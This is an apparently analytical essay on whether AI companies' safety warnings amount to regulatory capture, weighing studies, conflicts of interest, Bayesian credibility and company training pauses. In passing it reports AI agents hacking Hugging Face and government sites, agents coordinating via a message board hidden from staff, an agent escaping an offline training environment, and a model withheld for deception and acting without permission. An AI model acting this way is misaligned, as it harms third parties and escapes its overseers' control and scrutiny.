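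The interviews are most useful for their descriptions of how companies influence policymakers. Interviewees mentioned workshops where companies told policymakers which harms were important, and a focus on generated text and images that left out police, military and surveillance uses. One said that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", where they have all the statistics and civil society groups have none. Others worried that voluntary commitments, including Anthropic's framework, were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. These descriptions fit Yew and Judge's account well.

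The counts are much weaker evidence. They record the number of interviews in which a channel was treated as important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. Interviewees who had just seen a table of channels probably mentioned some they wouldn't have thought of unprompted. Seventeen interviews, some arranged through acquaintances, can't represent all experts, so 15 out of 17 doesn't mean "88 per cent of experts". Leaving out company employees removed people with a reason to deny influence, but also the people who knew what the companies were trying to achieve. Interviewees also named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they would probably have disagreed about which outcomes were against the public interest.

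### What Birhane and colleagues found in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of capture in news reports. Seven experts met weekly for over ten months to discuss articles about AI regulation, and they used these discussions and earlier research to list 27 "mechanisms" of capture. These include lobbying, bribery, the revolving door, hyping technology, "playing victim" and disregarding existing laws.

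The team then coded 100 articles. Researchers had shared 25 of these in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The team's searches returned 24,629 results. It kept only Reuters stories with headlines containing words such as "OpenAI", "Musk", "antitrust" or "regulat-", narrowed these by hand to 181 that seemed relevant, and sampled the 75 from those.

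Two people read each article separately, then agreed on a final set of labels, dropping any that one of them thought the evidence didn't support. This left 249 instances, 79 in the forum articles and 170 in the Reuters ones. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. Articles from around the French summit in early 2025 averaged about three mechanisms each, compared with about two in the earlier periods.

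The total of 249 depends heavily on who coded the articles and which articles they read. Before discussing their choices, the two coders had picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, at least one in common for another 44, and none in common for 35. Discussion is a legitimate way to resolve such differences, but another pair might well have reached a different total. The results also varied by source, with coders finding lobbying in 40 per cent of the forum set and 3 per cent of the Reuters set. In addition, a search for headlines about companies and rules will mostly return articles in which companies argue about regulation.

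Many of the instances aren't capture as Wei and colleagues use the term, either. One of the most common categories was "elusion of law", which covers companies that break or stretch antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour laws. For example, a company that trains its model on pirated books may be breaking the law, but it hasn't persuaded anyone to change it.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the extent of capture or whether any mechanism affected a regulatory outcome. One of the researchers says in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* that "we cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempted capture and citizens' loss of power. They still urge policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency, which is a strong recommendation to base on a study with those limits. They do show that news stories about AI regulation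 regularly describe companies trying to influence or avoid the rules, and that officials often repeat the companies' arguments.

To show that companies caused a rule to be weakened, an investigator would have to follow it through its drafts. Birhane and colleagues mention a promising candidate, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Industry took part in the drafting, and critics say that each version was weaker than the last until protections for human rights became optional. The investigator would need to match the deletions to what companies had asked for and rule out other explanations, such as that governments would have loosened the rules anyway to attract investment.

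Both studies support the fear that regulation will be weak much better than they support the claim that companies weaken it by talking about safety. Birhane and colleagues identified 11 arguments that recurred in the articles as justifications for capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 per cent of articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15 per cent. Others appealed to national interest or competitiveness. None of the 11 was about extinction, and the closest to safety talk was a less common argument for self-regulation.

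Wei and colleagues' interviewees similarly described companies warning of an AI race with China, and executives promoting engineers because those engineers weren't worried about AI. Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy* names Andreessen, IBM and Meta as major lobbyists against regulation, and none of them is known for warning about extinction. Companies that want weak rules can more simply argue that AI is safe and valuable and that the government should leave it alone.

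### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

The accusation also assumes that attention to extreme risks draws attention away from other problems. The editors of *Nature* took this view in 2023, when they told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* is one of several replies to this view.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They break the distraction argument into four supposed effects of talking about extinction: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies turn those discussions towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

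They find the argument largely unsupported. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom than safety talk. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions, but usually by playing risks down. And in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right.

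Some of the paper's evidence is weaker. It notes that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", but a company can apologise for a product without asking for a law about it. The deepfake bills show that legislators still gave present harms some attention, but not that they gave them as much as they would have otherwise. One of the paper's seven authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development. The paper concedes that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias from a model's training data may do nothing about existential risk.

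In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. In three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

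The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which people in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. One sign of distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051), and it did not show up in the larger third experiment.

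A LessWrong forum post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, took this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. That caution is justified because survey respondents can give every risk the top rating, while legislative committees have limited hearing time and foundations have limited money. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, not to years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of related research, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

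Talk of extinction could also weaken regulation by failing to move people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction could help keep the public quiet, whether it comes from a company that wants that result or a campaigner who sincerely believes in the risk.

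Evidence about experts and institutions is thinner. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8 per cent. Concentration of power and disinformation came next, just ahead of dangerous capabilities in AI systems themselves. Extreme risks have evidently not crowded out these experts' other concerns, though the survey doesn't show where governments or funders direct their effort.

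Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, came closer to measuring effort. They searched the 2022–2025 technical documents of seven leading AI model series for words related to different harms. Discrimination and hate speech had been a main concern from the start, which counts against the idea that companies discuss only distant dangers. Cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction got more attention in the last two of those years. But the documents had very little on addiction to chatbots or on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising because AI does the work. Research papers had the same gap. Only ten of about 18,000 papers at the top AI conferences in 2025 dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health.

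The neglected harms come from people using the product too much, which no company has an obvious financial reason to discourage. Chalkidis and Søgaard list corporate incentives and academic capture among the likely causes of the neglect, but they admit that the list rests heavily on their own perception. They also note that addiction is harder to detect than a slur or a bomb recipe. Their search terms didn't cover loss of control over AI, so they can't say whether extinction replaced addiction on the research agenda. Companies and academics might have neglected addiction even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

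## Why company influence makes the accusations easier to believe

Some of the sharpest complaints about AI companies' role in safety work come from people who think AI could kill everyone. They fear that the public won't believe warnings from safety researchers, even true ones, because the field is so close to the industry whose products it studies. These critics rarely accuse the companies of inventing the danger.

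Hermle (2024) made an early version of this complaint in *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay argues that frontier AI companies have to maximise profit, because the investors and cloud providers who pay for training can take their money elsewhere. It therefore counts a company's policy work as lobbying, even if its staff mean well. People in AI safety often consider joining a company's lobbying team a good career move, although in most industries a campaigner who did this would look like a traitor. The essay argues that companies' proposals get less scrutiny as a result. It makes an exception for technical safety research, since companies also want products that work reliably.

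Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, criticises the AI safety field more harshly. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), he complained that AI policy groups worry about respectability when most people haven't heard of the risk of extinction. In a later LessWrong essay, he turned to the organisations that test AI models from outside, such as METR and Apollo Research. Companies decide whether and when these evaluators get access to a model, and what they must keep secret. Staff also move between the companies and the evaluators, and METR's chief executive used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. Alfour writes that insiders told him they would lose access if they criticised the companies in public.

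*What just happened?*, another essay from inside the field, describes how alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, helped the three leading companies push ahead "under the banner of safety".

### The argument in five premises

Put together, these complaints amount to an argument about credibility:

1. AI companies gain or lose money depending on what people believe about AI risk and what governments do about it.
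2. Many people who warn about AI risk depend on those companies for pay, shares, access or grants.
3. Most listeners can't check the warnings themselves, so they have to judge the people who give them.
4. A warning deserves less weight if the speaker would probably have given it whether or not it was true.
5. Listeners can't easily tell which speakers would have done that.

A reasonable listener will give warnings from the AI safety field less weight than the same warnings from people with no ties to the companies, even if every speaker is honest and right.

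All these premises are empirical except the fourth, which follows from the rules of probability. Hardly anyone would dispute the first, though it doesn't settle whether companies profit more from frightening people or from calming them.

Conflicts of interest are easy to document for company staff, who do a large part of the safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any American university it tracked. People outside the companies can have conflicts too. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), Karnofsky announced that he was moving to a think tank. A reader, Adam Scholl, guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people with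 the most money to lose from a pause in AI development. Karnofsky replied that he had a significant conflict of interest that "isn't going away". He thought selling his wife's shares wouldn't help much, because he couldn't claim to be impartial while married to the company's president. He has since joined Anthropic.

The third premise is strong for forecasts about systems that nobody has built yet, but much weaker for published experiments that other researchers can repeat.

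### How far a warning should change a listener's mind

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the fourth premise. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that some risk from AI is real. If the risk were real, there is a 90 per cent chance that a company would warn about it. If it were not, there is still a 60 per cent chance that the company would warn about it, perhaps because the warning impresses investors or helps to pass a law that the company wants.

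In 100 such cases, 20 of the risks are real and the company warns about 18 of them. It also warns about 48 of the 80 that are not real. Only 18 of its 66 warnings are correct, so hearing one should raise the listener's belief that the risk is real from 20 per cent to about 27 per cent.

Now suppose the speaker would give a false warning with probability 0.1. The 18 correct warnings come with only 8 false ones, and the listener's belief should rise to about 69 per cent. In general, if *p* is the belief beforehand, *a* the probability of a warning when the risk is real and *b* the probability of a warning when it is not, then

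belief after the warning = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Both speakers are equally good at reporting real dangers and differ only in *b*, which covers honest mistakes as well as lies. An engineer whose friends all expect a catastrophe may sincerely warn about one that isn't coming, so sincerity alone doesn't restore a speaker's credibility.

If a company would warn about AI risk whether or not the risk was real, that is a good reason to ignore the warning, but not to conclude that AI is safe, as critics sometimes do. The self-interested warning still raised the listener's belief a little. A company's warning would be evidence against the risk only if the company were more likely to give it when the risk was imaginary.

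The answer also depends on whether the companies' interests encourage exaggeration or silence about the risks. Sacks and other critics of Anthropic think they encourage exaggeration, which would make *b* high. Alfour thinks that closeness to companies makes evaluators keep quiet. If he is right, *b* is low and the warnings that do get out should count for more, but the evaluators' silence shouldn't reassure anyone. Actions that companies have taken against their own interests are also relevant.

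### When many voices count as few

People who warn about AI often point out how many others agree with them. Agreement means less when the same influence lies behind it. Statisticians meet a similar problem in surveys, where members of one household tend to give similar answers, and they correct for it with the formula

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Here *n* is the number of voices and *r* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 if they err independently to 1 if they all make the same mistakes. The result is the number of independent voices that would carry the same information. For twelve voices with a correlation of 0.5, it is 12 / 6.5, or about 1.8. Averaging many opinions tends to cancel out independent errors, but not an error that everybody shares.

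| Correlation between errors | What twelve voices are worth | The most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand speakers would provide less evidence than two independent ones. In the earlier example, twelve independent warnings from speakers as unreliable as the company would raise the listener's belief from 20 per cent to 97 per cent. Treating twelve correlated warnings as 1.8 independent ones, a rough approximation, gives about 35 per cent.

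Nobody has measured this correlation for AI safety groups. They do share funders, chiefly Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* points out that Coefficient Giving funded AI safety work before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so the funding can't have begun as a way to help either company. But the overlap may grow. An Anthropic employee said in an online discussion that the company matches early staff's donations of shares three to one, on up to half of their holdings. A nonprofit that hopes for some of this money has a financial interest in Anthropic doing well.

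Groups that share a funder don't necessarily share errors, since a foundation may have picked twelve groups that had each come to the same view on their own. But it probably didn't fund the groups that came to the opposite view. A listener who counted the twelve would then learn little about how many people had studied the question and ended up worried.

### Shares and the people who raise the alarm

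AI companies give their staff shares. In *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, Scholl (2024) pointed out that almost everyone whose job is to warn about risks inside an AI company could therefore lose a lot of money by doing so. He proposed paying these employees in cash.

Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help design the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he estimated a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future, and wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He also worried that people would trust Anthropic more than they should because he had joined it.

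Carlsmith replied to Scholl that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing shares would remove much of it. He still planned to accept them for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own freedom and security. He also pointed out that if only safety staff had to take a pay cut, fewer people would want safety jobs.

Another Anthropic employee said that shares hardly affected their decisions, and that colleagues, friends and life in Berkeley or San Francisco biased them far more. A reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. Both may be right, but it makes little difference to credibility, because outsiders can find out whether somebody owns shares but can't check whether the shares influence that person. Another participant said that many people already dismiss talk of extinction as good for business, so anyone who speaks to the public should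 be visibly free of financial conflicts of interest.

Scholl's proposal also drew a good counter-argument. An evaluator who owns shares and still raises the alarm is giving up money, which makes the alarm more convincing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an evaluator paid in cash raises the alarm about 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. A colleague paid in shares is more reluctant, and does so for 50 per cent of dangerous models and 2 per cent of safe ones. Someone who starts out 20 per cent sure that a model is dangerous should then believe the following:

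| Evaluator's pay | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 69% | 3% |
| Shares | 86% | 11% |

A warning is more persuasive when it comes from an evaluator who owns shares in the company. But this evaluator doesn't report half of the dangerous models, so a clean report from them is weaker evidence that a model is safe. Evaluators are there to catch dangerous models, so paying them in cash looks better than paying them in shares. The person who raised the counter-argument eventually agreed.

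Replacing shares with cash needn't be expensive either. One participant estimated that researchers at the large AI companies earn $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares. Paying a thousand of them entirely in cash would cost about $600 million more a year. Doing the same for 30 evaluators would cost less than $20 million.

### Accusers with something to gain

The same reasoning applies to people who accuse the safety field of capture. A start-up investor may have a 0.9 probability of calling a licensing law capture if it is capture, and a 0.6 probability if it isn't. Like the company's warning, that accusation should raise a listener's confidence in the claim from 20 per cent to 27 per cent. Criticism from a supporter of regulation such as Karpf should count for more.

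Alfour also has a stake. He co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. He ends his essay against evaluators by recommending that the evaluators' donors support ControlAI instead.

Accusers can also repeat one another. On 14 September 2026, Bass (2026) posted on X that Anthropic had built a "regulatory capture machine" out of nonprofits with shared funding. Three days later, Crozier (2026) made a similar accusation in the *Washington Examiner* article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. If both relied on the same records, or one prompted the other, the second accusation adds little evidence to the first.

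In election campaigns, voters often can't tell how many different donors are paying for the advertisements they see. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reports that Leading the Future, a group with ties to OpenAI, raised more than $50 million to support candidates who want weaker regulation. Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards, passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit on campaign advertising, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Build American AI, which promotes a federal framework that OpenAI favours, doesn't name its donors either.

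### Where the argument fails

Even a believable accusation may be false. In early 2026 Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million but barred the group from using it to influence federal elections. Several newspapers reported that the money would pay for election advertising, which was easy to believe about a company that wanted new AI laws. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the reports before Transformer discovered the restriction.

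Bass similarly claimed that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". His post drew nearly five million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. The connection Bass describes is through a foundation that holds Anthropic shares. That might be a good reason to ask whether METR's funders want Anthropic to do well, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic pays METR.

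Readers of Alfour's essay argued about how much such connections prove. He had mentioned that the head of safety at the US government's AI institute once shared a house with Amodei. One reader complained that this was nine years ago. Another called it guilt by association, adding that expertise is scarce and that financial regulators also hire from Wall Street. Alfour replied that a connection can be evidence without being proof, and that outsiders need such evidence because companies reveal so little. He is right that a connection can be evidence, but an old friendship is weak evidence. An evaluator's record of publishing results that embarrass companies is a much better guide to its independence.

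Keeping a distance from the companies also has disadvantages. *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the argument that some safety researchers should work inside the leading companies, if only to know what is going on there. Evaluators who work with companies also learn how to test models. Alfour thinks their work is useless without laws to stop the release of dangerous models, and wrote that no such laws exist. His readers replied that the EU's code of practice already calls for outside evaluation, and that legislators can more easily require a test if somebody knows how to run it.

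An unbiased outsider may still be a poor guide, because it is hard to tell whether a risk is real without access to the models. Suppose such an outsider would warn with probability 0.5 if a risk were real and 0.3 if it were not. A listener who thought the risk 20 per cent likely should raise that estimate to about 29 per cent after the outsider's warning, only slightly above the 27 per cent that a warning from the self-interested company would justify. The outsider would also miss half of the real dangers, compared with a tenth for the company.

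## The reply that the case for AI safety does not rest on the companies

People who work on AI safety reply that scientists feared AI long before any frontier AI company existed, that safety advocates and the companies often disagree, and that a warning can be true no matter who gives it. The companies add that they know things nobody else knows and that they have made sacrifices for safety.

### The worry is older than the companies

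In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that a machine might carry out its instructions too fast for people to step in, so they should be sure to ask for what they really wanted. Five years later the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines better than itself. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided they could keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed these ideas from the early 2000s, most fully in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.

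DeepMind dates from 2010, OpenAI from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021, so the companies can't have invented the danger to win over investors or legislators. But the age of the worry doesn't show that it is correct. Good also thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century. All three men were reasoning about machines that didn't exist yet, and much of the newer evidence about how AI systems behave comes from the companies.

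Some of the people who worried early about AI's risks later founded or funded those companies. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dates his own work on AI's risks to 2016. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who paid for early research on existential risk, invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first big funding round. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

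This history makes it more likely that the founders believed their warnings, since they gave them before there was much money to be made. But the companies and much of the safety field grew out of the same small group of people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. And a founder who decided in 2015 that AI was terribly dangerous, and that he was the right person to build it, had reached a conclusion that served his own interests.

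Scientists outside the companies are therefore better witnesses. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. He has said that part of him regrets his life's work, which does not seem like something he would say for personal gain. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, is similarly worried, but LeCun thinks they are wrong.

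Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments, not companies, commissioned after the Bletchley Park summit. About 30 countries nominated advisers to it. The first full edition, in January 2025, reported that experts disagree about whether people could lose control of AI, and that some consider it implausible. This conclusion is much milder than many campaigners would like, but it is enough to justify taking the risk seriously.

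Even these witnesses have some ties to the industry. Hinton spent a decade at Google. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, has taken money from Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, and the International AI Safety Report uses some of the companies' own test results. But neither man relies on a frontier AI company for his salary, so no company could get him to withdraw a warning by threatening his job.

### Safety advocates attack the companies

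Open conflict between AI companies and safety groups suggests that the AI safety field is not a front for the industry. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised it. Elon Musk was suing the company over its plan to become a more conventional business, and OpenAI said it wanted to know whether he was behind its critics. One target was Encode, a small group that had campaigned for California's SB 53 and had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case. Its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a demand for his private messages to legislators and former OpenAI employees. Encode denied taking money from Musk.

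OpenAI's question was reasonable for at least one recipient, the Future of Life Institute, because Musk had given it $10 million in 2015. It's harder to see why a lawsuit about OpenAI's structure required a nonprofit's correspondence about a safety bill. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that it didn't "seem great".

The companies' employees have criticized them too. Jacob Coxon, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic for three years, resigned on 8 September 2026. In a post, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* reported that the post had more than 170 million views within days.

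Coxon anticipated the charge that this was marketing. *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* (Indulgexpress) quotes him as saying that executives tone down their language for the press and "express fear privately". If he is right, the companies are understating their fears, the opposite of what Sacks accuses them of. This is one man's account of private conversations and deserves the same caution as Andreessen's story about the Biden administration. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gives it some support. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger put the risk of extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

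The Los Angeles Times reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who accuses the companies of using talk of danger to defuse pressure for action, advised Coxon before he resigned. So the two men's criticisms aren't fully independent. But when Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let departing staff keep their shares.

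The most public attack came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center had also published the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 prominent signatories to the new statement on the first day, and the total later passed 1,000. The signatories objected that Anthropic warns about AI that can improve itself while racing to build it, has weakened its safety pledges, and has "lobbied for self-serving regulation".

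The signatories had little else in common. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* names the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart (economics) and Sheldon Glashow (physics), as well as co-founders of Hugging Face and Musk's xAI. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) adds Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for AI to develop faster. It also points out that the statement concerns Anthropic's conduct and isn't a technical test of its models. Some signatories could gain if Anthropic lost customers. The Center for AI Safety's director, Dan Hendrycks, became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023, on a one-dollar salary and with no shares.

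In *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, the Center for AI Safety also admitted that safety organisations had criticised Anthropic relatively little, and blamed their fear of losing money and jobs. This weakens the argument from conflict. The Center called Anthropic's leadership "roughly" the field's only funder, which is an exaggeration, since Coefficient Giving has paid for much of the field, including the Center. But the Center's observation about how little they had criticised Anthropic is still striking, because it knows these organisations well.

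There had been some earlier criticism. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ for safety, and another nonprofit, SaferAI, gave it 35 out of 100, according to Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025). Those were the highest marks any company received, so Anthropic could have quoted them in its marketing.

The quarrels refute the cruder accusation that safety advocates as a group speak for the companies, but not Yandle's version, since a Baptist who denounces bootleggers every week still helps them if he gets the bars closed on Sundays. The phrase about "self-serving regulation" is itself an accusation of attempted capture, made this time by a leading AI safety organisation.

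### When the source of a claim matters

Rejecting a claim because of its source is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. AI could be dangerous even if every executive who warned about it did so to sell shares. But the executives' motives still matter to most people, who have to decide whom to believe.

Readers can accept some AI incidents as facts without trusting any AI company. In the same way, customers can ignore a smoke alarm company's motive for talking about house fires, because the fire brigade publishes figures on how many houses burn. Hugging Face knows that somebody broke into its systems, whatever OpenAI says. The Los Angeles Times reports that Transluce, an outside evaluator, revealed that OpenAI's agents had also hacked American and Australian government websites.

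By contrast, Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent can't be compared with a record of past extinctions, so anyone who adopts it is relying mostly on his judgement. As in the belief-updating example, it is therefore relevant that Anthropic pays him.

A true claim can also mislead if the speaker has picked it from many others. A company might accurately report ten tests in which its model behaved well and leave out an eleventh in which it didn't. Checking the ten results more carefully wouldn't reveal the omission, so readers need to know who chose them.

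Accepting a danger doesn't mean accepting a company's remedy. Wiener and Good support the idea that people might lose control of machines, but they said nothing about antitrust waivers or a $500 million revenue threshold. Somebody could agree with everything Bengio has written about the risk and still suspect that a particular bill would mainly protect Anthropic. Most accusations of capture concern the remedy, so the long history of worry about AI does little to answer them.

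### What only the companies know

The companies' strongest claim to a place in the debate is that they have the evidence. Only they can see how an unreleased model behaves or read the logs when something goes wrong, so legislators who refused to listen to them would write worse laws.

The companies have far more information than anyone else, but they don't always look at it. The attack on Hugging Face is a good example. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI staff's later account, the agents had worked together for months before the attack, leaving each other notes on a message board that employees didn't know about. Outsiders couldn't have discovered this without OpenAI's records, but OpenAI had those records all along and missed it. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called keeping track of what agents do "101" for a frontier developer.

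AI companies also have reasons to interpret evidence about their own models kindly. After Claude hacked outside systems during tests, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that this was best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence that the model had bad goals. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later retreated from that letter. Anthropic may have believed its first explanation, but members of Congress had no good way to check it, which is the problem with relying on the company's expertise.

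Outsiders can do useful work when a company lets them in. Anthropic allowed METR to examine internal data and interview staff, and METR estimated that the company was improving its models at certain well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself. The public learned this because outsiders had access to Anthropic's internal information. The argument from expertise is therefore a good reason to consult companies and make them disclose more, but a poor reason to let them decide the rules.

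### What the pauses and delays cost

The companies can also point to times when they slowed down. Slowing down is good evidence about their motives only if a company that cared just about profit would not have done it.

Suppose a pause costs a company *c* and brings it commercial gains of *g*, perhaps through a better product or fewer lawsuits. A purely profit-seeking company will pause if *g* is greater than *c*. A company that would also give up *s* for safety will pause if *g* + *s* is greater than *c*. The two companies behave differently only when *c* is between *g* and *g* + *s*.

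As an invented example, if a pause costs $300 million and saves $400 million in lawsuits, both companies will pause, and outsiders will learn nothing about either company's motives. If it saves only $100 million, the profit-seeker won't pause, but the other company still will if it values the extra safety at more than $200 million.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced its first pause, a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. Work on products continued throughout the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" but gives no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack had probably cost $4 million to $15 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI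 puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing costs of the work it covers, and OpenAI said it wouldn't pass this on to customers.

OpenAI's safety policy had committed it to pausing development if a model reached a "Critical" level of skill at cyberattacks, and the company thought its unreleased Astra model might have reached that level. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, called OpenAI's efforts legitimate. OpenAI deserves some credit for keeping its promise, because companies can and do rewrite these policies when they become inconvenient.

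The second pause came in late September, after an agent in a supposedly offline training environment reached a chatbot on the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that OpenAI's test agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected its training systems to the outside. The company restarted frontier training on 1 October without internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

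A profit-seeking company would very probably have made the September pause too. OpenAI's agents had broken into another business that summer, and a second attack on that scale could have brought lawsuits and frightened off customers. Similarly, a carmaker's recall of cars with faulty brakes does not prove that it puts safety before profit.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the decision as an example of the company pacing itself. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, however, Altman treated it as a normal business decision, since users wouldn't have liked the model. The decision did set OpenAI back, because it left Anthropic with a clear lead among the most capable models.

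Anthropic said in August that it didn't need to slow down, but by 2 September it had paused some training after hacks by its own agents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In late November, Amodei announced that the company would postpone its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. He said no particular incident had prompted this delay of at least six weeks, which makes it better evidence than OpenAI's pauses.

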